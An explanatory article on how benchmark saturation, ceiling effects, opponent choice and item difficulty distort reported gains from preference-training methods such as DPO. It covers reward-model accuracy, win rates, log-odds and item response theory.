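# How saturated benchmarks and uneven baselines distort measured gains from preference methods

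## How gains from preference methods are measured

Preference methods train a language model on judgments that one answer is better than another. To make a chat model, developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and finally use preference methods to shift it toward the answers people like better. Preferences help because many requests have no single correct reply. For example, there are many good ways to apologize to a sister, but most people can pick the better of two attempts.

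The lack of an answer key also makes progress hard to measure, so researchers rely on more comparisons. Some report the accuracy of a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. Others report how often the trained language model's answers beat another model's. Most claims that one preference method improves on another are based on a rise in one of these two numbers.

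### From one preference pair to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Answer in two sentences." One model answers correctly in two sentences, and another answers correctly in five paragraphs. An annotator prefers the short answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make a preference pair, and a training set holds many thousands of these pairs. Besides human annotators, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) counts automatic checks against a known truth and the judgments of other language models as sources of preferences.

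The pair can go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. To learn from pairs, the reward model needs a rule that connects two scores with a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

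chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model gives the short answer 1.5 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the short answer. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher chance to the choices annotators made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model's score means little on its own. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%.

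Developers then use the finished reward model to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. In this training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Arena, the public voting site formerly known as Chatbot Arena, also trains a reward model for evaluation, using millions of its users' votes between pairs of answers.

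Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. The algebra behind it, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the reinforcement learning problem. Developers want high reward, but they also penalize the model for drifting far from where it began. For any given reward, the ideal solution is the starting model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. Turned around, this means that the reward can be read off the language model itself, from how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Put that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and the result is

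chance that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − d)))

Here c is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. The quantity d is the same for the rejected answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its start. For the sky pair, both ratios are 1 at first, so the predicted chance is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the short answer and halves that of the long one, c − d becomes 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the chance rises to 53.5%. Training raises this chance across all the pairs at once.

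The starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, stays frozen throughout. DPO's authors and users call it the reference model.

DPO has many successors. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with seven, including IPO, SimPO and ORPO. Most keep the two stages, SFT and then preference training, and change the loss. Showing that a new variant's loss is better than DPO's therefore requires a measured result.

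### Accuracy on a reward model benchmark

The sky pair could also be a test item. A reward model scores both answers, and the item counts as correct if the preferred answer gets the higher score. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 pass, and so do 0.51 and 0.50, because accuracy ignores the size of the gap. The benchmark's main score is the share of items counted as correct.

A reward model that scored answers at random would get half the items right on a benchmark with two answers per item. RewardBench is the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Its 50% chance floor leaves only the upper half of the scale for real differences, which Malik and colleagues cite as a reason for changing the format. In RewardBench 2, most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the floor to 25%.

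RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. The last domain has its own scoring rule, which also checks that the model does not strongly favor one right answer over another. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each item counts for more in a smaller domain. One more correct item raises the final score by about 0.10 points in precise instruction following, which has 160 prompts, and by about 0.03 points in staying on topic, which has 495. Two reward models can therefore get the same number of items right but receive different final scores.

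### Win rate against a fixed opponent

Accuracy describes the reward model. To test a language model after training, researchers have it and a second model answer the same prompts, then ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which answer is better. Human judges are slow and expensive. In *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 1,000 human judgments cost $300 and took about ten hours of work, while GPT-4 made the same number for under $14 in 24 minutes. GPT-4 also matched the majority view of the human annotators slightly more often than a single annotator did (69.2% against 65.7%). This is why most published comparisons now use an AI judge. The agreement rates also show that judges, whether human or AI, often disagree about which answer is better.

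The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate's answer to its opponent's, with a tie usually counted as half a win. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out that any such measure should give 50% when a model is compared with itself, and that swapping the candidate and the opponent should change a score of x% to (100 − x)%.

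The Bradley–Terry model has both properties, and it works for whole models as well as single answers. If a candidate has a strength of 0.9 and its opponent 0.5, the difference is 0.4 and the candidate's predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. Swapping the two strengths gives about 40%.

Evaluators compare every model with the same opponent mostly to reduce the number of judgments. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the judgments needed for a full tournament, in which every model meets every other and each pair of answers is shown in both orders. For 20 models and 500 prompts, that is 190,000 judgments. Comparing each model with a single outside opponent takes only 20,000, but the candidates never face each other. Any difference in quality between two candidates must then be inferred from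 their results against the outside opponent, and how well it shows depends on how strong that opponent is.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two benchmarks of this type supply most of the win rates in papers on preference methods. The older one, AlpacaEval, has 805 prompts chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. A typical prompt is "How did US states get their names?" The leaderboard's own description, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, says that the set "consists mainly of simple instructions."

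The fixed opponent was at first text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, but it soon became too easy to beat. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 itself won 95.3% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. On January 3, 2024, the maintainers moved to AlpacaEval 2.0, with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, to make the benchmark harder and closer to the state of the art. GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6% in the new version because both the opponent and the judge had changed. It is impossible to tell from these two figures how much each change contributed.

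The new judge also scores each prompt on a finer scale. In the first version, each prompt counted as a win or a loss, with half a win only if the two answers were identical. In version 2.0, the judge outputs a probability, so a prompt on which it gives the candidate a 55% chance of being the better answer adds 0.55 of a win. Since March 12, 2024, the default score has been a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

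The group behind Chatbot Arena built Arena-Hard to meet the demand for tougher prompts. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how they made version 0.1. They took 200,000 queries from the site and sorted them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it needs domain knowledge or problem solving. The group kept 250 topics whose prompts met at least six of the seven criteria on average, and drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

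The opponent in version 0.1 is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 release of GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, because AI judges tend to favor answers in a particular position. It chooses among five verdicts: much better, better, about equal, worse, much worse. LMSYS then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the verdicts and converts the strengths into win rates against the opponent.

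An Arena-Hard score therefore depends on the strength of each preference and can differ from the share of prompts won. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that the benchmark counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one, and a tie as half. A model with one strong win and two slight losses has lost most of its matches but scores 60%, because it is credited with three wins to two. LMSYS found that these graded verdicts help to tell models apart. However, Gao and colleagues found in controlled comparisons that the five-point scale almost always matched Chatbot Arena's ranking less well than a plain choice between two answers did. Arena-Hard's prompts always gave a better match than AlpacaEval's, so the benchmark's strength seems to come from its prompts rather than its scoring.

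Scores on version 0.1 of Arena-Hard neared the ceiling, as they had on the first AlpacaEval. The top score was 82.6% in April 2024, and by November LMArena's project page, *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), listed OpenAI's o1-mini at 92.0%. Version 2.0 has new prompts and new opponents. Its main part has 500 hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the opponent and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. A second part has 250 creative writing prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the opponent for these is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the two versions, an "Arena-Hard score" can therefore refer to any of three opponents, and readers cannot interpret it without knowing which one was used.

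### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Dubois and colleagues use it for the fixed opponent that every candidate model faces. In papers that propose a new training method, it more often means the comparison method, the existing method that the new one claims to beat. A reported gain is the win rate of the model trained with the new method minus that of the model trained with the comparison method, both against the same fixed opponent. A different opponent changes both win rates. Careless tuning of the comparison method lowers only the second win rate, which increases the reported gain by the same amount.

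DPO's reference model is used in training and is different from the fixed opponent used in judging, although "reference" is also a common name for the opponent. Gao and colleagues write of a "reference system," and AlpacaEval's software has a setting for "reference outputs." It is safest to tell the two apart by how they are used. The opponent's answers go to the judge alongside every candidate's, while the DPO reference model's probabilities go into the loss.

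In an invented but typical example, a research team starts from an SFT model, trains one copy with DPO and another with a new method, and tests both on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. The frozen SFT model is the reference model during DPO training, DPO is the comparison method, and o3-mini is the fixed opponent on the benchmark. The DPO copy scores 41% and the other 44%, so the team reports a gain of three points and credits its method. But the gain also depends on the choice of prompts, the opponent, the judge's biases, and how long the team spent tuning DPO, and any of these could have contributed to the rise.

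## Why the same improvement looks smaller near the top of a scale

The team in the last example reported a gain of three points, from 41% to 44%. Against a much weaker opponent, the two win rates might have been 94% and 97%. The gain would still be three points, but the new method would have halved the losses, from six in a hundred to three. In the original example, losses fell only from 59 in a hundred to 56.

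A model that already wins 94% of the time can raise its win rate by at most 6 percentage points. Measured differences shrink as scores approach the highest value a test allows, which is called the ceiling effect. A method that works equally well on two models can therefore look much better on the weaker one.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Percentages stop at 0 and 100, but log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper or lower limit. A win rate of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 90% is 2.20 and 97% is 3.48. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win equal the candidate's strength minus its opponent's, so training that adds 0.5 to the candidate's strength raises its log-odds by 0.5 against any opponent.

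The logistic curve converts log-odds back into percentages. It is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. At a win rate of p its slope is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.03 at 97%. A gain of 0.5 in log-odds therefore looks very different depending on where it starts:

| Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
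| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 97% | 98.2% | 1.2 | 39% |

The first gain is about ten times the third in points, but the third removes the largest share of errors, and all three are equal in log-odds. An author can make the third result look large by reporting "39% fewer errors" or small by reporting "1.2 points."

Random noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gain does. On a benchmark with 500 prompts, the gain from a baseline of 50% is 3.9 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. The ratio falls to 2.1 for the gain from 90% and 1.2 for the gain from 97%. These figures treat the two scores being compared as independent. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two, so they would detect the first gain clearly and the second barely, and would probably miss the third. Detecting the third as clearly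 as the first would take about eleven times as many prompts.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard prompts, so their total scores do not follow the logistic curve exactly, but they also flatten near the top.

### When strong models seem to benefit less

Suppose a new method raises a weak model from 50% to 62.2% and a strong one from 90% to 93.7%. Both models gained 0.5 in log-odds, so the method helped them equally on that scale, even though the strong model gained fewer percentage points.

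Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor, here the training method, depends on another, here the model. Psychologists met the same problem in memory experiments, where recall is only an indirect measure of how much information is left in memory, and the exact relation between the two is usually unknown. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall falls in both, but further in the second, which a researcher would normally report as faster forgetting. Loftus drew four possible curves relating recall to the information left in memory, all consistent with the same recall scores. Under two of them forgetting is faster in the second condition, under another it is equally fast in both, and under the last it is slower in the second.

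Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60. They call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear, and they treat ceilings as only one case of this wider problem.

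If the new method beats DPO on the weak model but loses to it on the strong one, both results hold on any scale that preserves the order of scores. Noise aside, that would be good evidence that the method suits weak models better. If the method helps both models but helps one less, we need a reason to prefer one scale before concluding that it suits the other model better. Equal gains in points can also be unequal in log-odds. Going from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 in log-odds, while going from 95% to 98% adds 0.95.

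Log-odds measure strength correctly only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the judgments well. They are also very sensitive to single items near 100%. On a 500-item test, getting 499 items right instead of 498 raises the log-odds by about 0.7, and a perfect score makes them infinite. Wrong labels can also put the real ceiling below 100%, and log-odds then understate gains close to it.

### When percentage points are the right unit

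A gain in percentage points measures how many more requests out of every hundred get a good answer. If a company answers a million requests a day, going from 50% to 62.2% gives its users about 122,000 more good answers a day, and going from 97% to 98.2% gives them about 12,000. A company that can afford to improve only one of two such products should compare the gains in percentage points.

Medical researchers have long argued about whether to compare absolute or relative effects. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, reviewed 100 randomized trials with subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no main outcome, 17 compared subgroups by relative effect, nine by absolute effect and one by both. Andersen also divided the patients in two trials by initial risk. In a trial of blood pressure treatment, the relative effect was fairly constant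 across risk groups and the absolute effect varied more. In a trial of epinephrine for cardiac arrest, the reverse was true. Neither scale is therefore always more stable, and Andersen advises authors to report both or at least justify their choice. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* argues for absolute differences on the grounds that doctors and policy makers mainly want to prevent as many deaths as possible.

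For preference methods, points are useful in this way only if the test prompts resemble what users ask and beating the chosen opponent matters to those users. Log-odds are usually a better starting point for finding out whether a method works as well on strong models as on weak ones. If a paper reports the scores before and after training, and not only the gain, readers can calculate the gain in either points or log-odds.

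### What counts as saturation

A benchmark can no longer rank the best models when the differences between them become smaller than the noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are far below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

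Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy, which was true of 27 of their 52 benchmarks. This cutoff is easy to check, but a benchmark past it can still distinguish between models. With 10,000 items, for example, scores of 85% and 88% are clearly different.

The distinction between saturation and stagnation matters for tests of preference, where the top models may never get near 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) found that on mathematics benchmarks where the top models bunched together, the best scores were nearly perfect, while on most writing benchmarks the models bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign of a permanent limit, since good writing depends partly on taste that no prompt can specify. That is plausible, but a temporary plateau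 could produce the same scores.

Models with the same score on a saturated benchmark can still differ in ability, and comparing their correct solutions can help reveal the difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on items that the three best older models had all solved. An AI judge compared newer models' correct solutions to these items in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well each newer model would do on harder items. The squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every newer model had the average ability of the older models. The method was less reliable in earlier periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models, released in early 2025.

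### Testing the saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard with the fifth best:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (top score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

If the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. The team applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including RewardBench and Arena-Hard, and found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29. They warn that judge-based scores, such as Arena-Hard's, need a separate calculation of the standard error.

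Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age stood out in a regression that included the other properties. Neither asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice nor keeping the test data private made a clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

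Test size partly predicts saturation because of how the saturation index is calculated. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. The finding that larger tests saturate less would therefore appear to some extent in any data.

The formula also contains a choice that changes many of its results. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark with 500 items counts as if it had 22. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and very low indices. But large tests really are more precise. The last column of this table recalculates the index for their five worked examples with the full number of items:

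| Benchmark | Items | Top-to-fifth gap, in points | Published index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

MATH-500 drops from "very high" saturation to "low," and LiveCodeBench from "high" to "very low." In the team's own check with the real test sizes, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bins. The ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated, and the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the square root.

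However, using the real test size does not fix the labels. On MATH-500, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%, a difference of five questions. With all 500 items, that gap is 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require before they call two models different. "Low saturation" would be a poor label for MATH-500, because the test cannot separate its top five models and the best score is less than a point below the maximum.

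The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and doesn't measure whether that score is close to the maximum. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, so their count of saturated benchmarks includes some that have only stagnated.

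### The same benchmark on weaker and stronger models

A benchmark can work well for one model and poorly for another. In *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) tested ways of describing a user to an AI agent that plans trips, meetings and other tasks. The descriptions go into the prompt and the agent isn't trained on preferences, but the measurement problem is the same. The benchmark has 47 tasks in which a user's preferences may conflict, for example when a work deadline clashes with a family plan. An AI judge scores how well each plan respects the user's preferences.

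Shah compared one standard description with five alternatives, including no description at all. For each comparison, Shah also calculated the smallest difference that the benchmark would detect 80% of the time, and called a result resolved only if it was larger than that. Two of the comparisons measured the benefit of a rule for settling conflicts, which is part of the standard description, and of worked examples added to it. The log-odds here are calculated from Shah's average scores:

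| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the standard description | 71.0% | 82.8% | 95.4% |
| Tasks with a perfect score | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Comparisons resolved | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gain from the conflict rule, in points | 20.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| The same gain in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gain from worked examples, in points | 9.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
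| The same gain in log-odds | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The benchmark detected a difference in every comparison on the weakest model, but only in the two with the largest differences on Claude, the strongest. The ceiling is probably the main reason, although small differences were also harder to detect on Claude because it attempted each task once, while the other two models attempted each task five times.

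Shah concludes that the conflict rule matters most for the weakest model. That is true in points, but in log-odds Claude gained slightly more than Llama. The log-odds are approximate because the scores are averages of graded results rather than success rates, but they show that this pattern could come from the scale.

The benefit of the worked examples, by contrast, falls from Llama to Claude on both scales. To make the gains equal, a scale would have to stretch the 0.2 points between 95.4% and 95.6% to the same width as the 9.4 points between 71.0% and 80.4%. Shah's explanation is that examples help only where a model has room to improve. Shah also raises the possibility that strong models can already apply a stated rule without seeing an example.

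Even this decline is uncertain, because the gains for GPT-4o and Claude were both too small for the benchmark to detect. The smallest detectable gain was 1.7 points for Claude and 7.8 for Llama. Claude's lower threshold reflects its perfect scores on most tasks with or without the examples, which left little variation to measure, rather than greater precision. If the examples had helped Claude as much as Llama in log-odds, its score would have risen by about 1.8 points, barely enough to detect. Shah estimates that detecting a gain as small as GPT-4o's would take roughly 130 tasks, and recommends harder tasks to keep the benchmark useful for the strongest models.

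## What item response theory says about easy and hard test items

Shah's advice to use harder tasks doesn't specify how hard they should be, or for which models. One way to work this out is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the properties of test items together. Large educational tests such as PISA, which compares school systems, rely on it, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in their review *Item Response Theory*. In AI research the test takers are language models or reward models, and an item is a question, or a prompt with two or more answers to choose from.

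Accuracy weights every item equally, whereas item response theory (IRT) gives each item a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

### Four properties of a test item

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item in place of an opponent. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. The prompt about the blue sky makes an easy item if the rejected answer is a soup recipe, and a hard one if each answer is two fluent sentences but the rejected one gets the physics backwards.

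Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A pair in which one answer contains a clear factual error usually discriminates well. A pair of equally kind apologies to a sister discriminates poorly if the label records only one annotator's taste. Some papers multiply the discrimination, a, by 1.7 to bring the curve closer to the normal distribution, so discriminations from studies that use different formulas can't be compared directly.

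Both formulas leave out guessing, so they predict almost no success for a weak model on a hard item. The three-parameter model adds the chance floor, c:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When c is 0.5 for a choice between two answers and 0.25 for a choice among four, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 75% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. The floor, c, can also be lower than the guessing rate. For example, weak reward models may choose the wrong answer more than half the time if it is long and neatly formatted.

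The last parameter is an upper limit, d, which educational testers introduced to allow for careless slips by able students:

chance of a correct answer = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted this version to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and RewardBench 2. A low upper limit means that even a very strong model would often disagree with the label. Land and Bikel were looking for wrong labels, but the limit may also be low because the answers are equally good or the item is too hard for every model in the sample.

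### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Any set of abilities and item parameters gives a predicted chance of a correct answer for each cell. Multiplying the predicted chances of the observed results gives the likelihood of the whole table, and researchers usually choose the values that maximize it.

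One common procedure alternates between estimating item parameters and model abilities. It starts with a rough estimate of each model's ability, such as its average score, and finds the item parameters that best fit those estimates. It then holds the item parameters fixed, finds the best-fitting ability for each model, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use this procedure in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and warn that the settled values are not necessarily the best ones.

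If a model answers every item correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated ability goes to infinity. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of an item that every model gets right goes to negative infinity, and the item does nothing to separate the models. Researchers deal with these cases by limiting the range of the parameters, by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, or by dropping the items. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because all the generative models gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

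In the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so models with the same average score can get different ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu saw this in the government and politics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When they plotted ability against average score, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. Weighting each item by its discrimination nearly merged the bands.

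The table does not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only differences matter, as with reward model scores. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction either. The zero point and the unit must therefore come from a convention, as they do for temperature. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of those 114 models, and is not comparable with a 1.2 from a study of other models. The Rasch model needs a convention only for the zero point, because it fixes every discrimination at 1, which makes the unit one log-odds.

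### How much one item reveals

Item information measures how much one item's result narrows the estimate of a model's ability. It equals the squared slope of the item's curve, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A steeper curve or a less noisy result gives more information. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

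For an item with a chance floor and an upper limit of 1, Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, give the formula

information = (1 − c)a²x² / ((c + x)(1 + x)²), where x = exp(a(θ − b))

If the difficulty equals the model's ability, x is 1 and the formula shrinks to a²(1 − c) / (4(1 + c)). This table gives the information for a discrimination of 1:

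| Difficulty compared with the model's ability | Two answers | Four answers | No guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units easier | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Equal | 0.083 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 units harder | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.045 |

At equal difficulty, a pair gives a third as much information as an item that nobody can guess. To get the standard error down to 0.1, a benchmark would need 1,200 such pairs, 667 items with four answers, or 400 items without guessing. This supports the move to four answers in RewardBench 2. Using four answers reduces the number of items needed but not the computing, since a reward model must score twice as many answers per item. Pairs give 0.042 units of information per scored answer, and four-answer items give 0.038.

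Guessing also makes an item that is too hard much less useful than one that is too easy. A pair three units too hard gives about a tenth of the information of a pair three units too easy, because most correct answers to the hard pair are luck. The most informative pair has a difficulty a little below the model's ability. Chang and Ying's formula for the best difficulty implies that the model gets this pair right about 81% of the time. The figure is 68% with four answers and 50% without guessing. A developer who makes a pairwise benchmark as hard as possible will therefore measure most reward models badly.

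A highly discriminating item gives more information only when its difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability. If guessing is ignored, an item with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1.0 when ability equals difficulty, four times that of an item with a discrimination of 1. When ability and difficulty are three units apart, its value falls to 0.010, less than a quarter of the other item's.

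The most informative items for a language model therefore change as it improves. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models and simulated a training run with steadily rising ability. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end. The two-parameter model does not account for guessing, so it probably overstates how useful hard items are for weak models.

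### How the mix of items changes a gain

Suppose a benchmark of 100 pairs contains easy items with a difficulty of −2, middling ones at 0 and hard ones at 2, all with a discrimination of 1. A new preference method raises a reward model's ability from 1.0 to 1.5. One version of the benchmark has 80 easy, 10 middling and 10 hard items, and another has 10 easy, 10 middling and 80 hard. The gains in this table come from unrounded scores:

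| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 97.6% | 98.5% | 0.9 |
| Middling items | 86.6% | 90.9% | 4.3 |
| Hard items | 63.4% | 68.9% | 5.4 |
| Mostly easy benchmark | 93.1% | 94.8% | 1.7 |
| Mostly hard benchmark | 69.2% | 74.0% | 4.9 |

The same improvement looks almost three times as large on the mostly hard benchmark, but a larger gain in points is not always easier to detect. For a model halfway between the two abilities, a medium-difficulty item provides information of 0.076, compared with 0.053 for a hard item. Accuracy on the hard items is closer to 50%, where results are noisier.

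In this example the better model is more likely to answer every kind of item correctly, so no mix of items can give it the lower score, except by chance. The same is true whenever answers depend on a single ability and the probability of a correct answer rises with that ability on every item. As Chen and colleagues explain, the test taker with the higher estimated ability then has the better predicted result on every item.

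Two models can change places only if each is better at something. Reward model A might have trained mostly on everyday chat, and reward model B on mathematics and code:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 98% | 92% |
| Middling items | 85% | 84% |
| Hard items | 60% | 70% |
| Mostly easy benchmark | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| Mostly hard benchmark | 66.3% | 73.6% |

Model A leads by 3.9 points on one benchmark, and Model B leads by 7.3 points on the other. Both results are correct, so the choice between the models depends on what they will be used for.

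### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general theory in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treat a benchmark as a distribution over that scale. The reported difference between two models is then the average of their differences at each item's difficulty.

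A mismatch arises when this distribution differs from the one the evaluator cares about, such as the difficulty of real users' requests. Sun and colleagues measure it as the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that

error in the reported difference ≤ L × mismatch

where L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the two models changes with difficulty. In the last example, let the easy, middling and hard items sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, with straight lines between them. A's lead changes fastest between the middling and the hard items, from +1 point to −10, so L is 22 points per unit. To turn the mostly easy benchmark into the mostly hard one, 70 of the 100 items must cross the whole scale, a mismatch of 0.7. The theorem therefore allows an error of up to 15.4 points, and the actual change in A's lead is 11.2.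 A lead of more than 15.4 points could not have reversed. For real models L is usually unknown, so the theorem is better at explaining how a comparison goes wrong than at certifying that it is right.

Sun and colleagues recommend spreading items evenly over all difficulties if the evaluator has no particular use in mind. They prove that an even spread is the only target that protects the average difference between two models in the worst case, when nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ. The argument depends on their difficulty scale, which runs from the easiest item to the hardest, so one extreme item can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. An even spread also includes many items that provide little information about any one model. It suits a benchmark meant to track models over a long period, while a comparison of two similar models needs items near their level.

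The second problem is a coverage gap, a stretch of the difficulty scale with no items. Suppose training raises a model's success rate by at least some fixed amount throughout a band of difficulties, and perhaps nowhere else. If the band is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee to detect the gain more often than it raises false alarms, however many times researchers sample the model's answers. The whole band could lie inside that gap, leaving the success rate on every item unchanged. If the band is wider than the largest gap, at least one item must fall inside it, and enough repeated answers to that item will reveal the gain.

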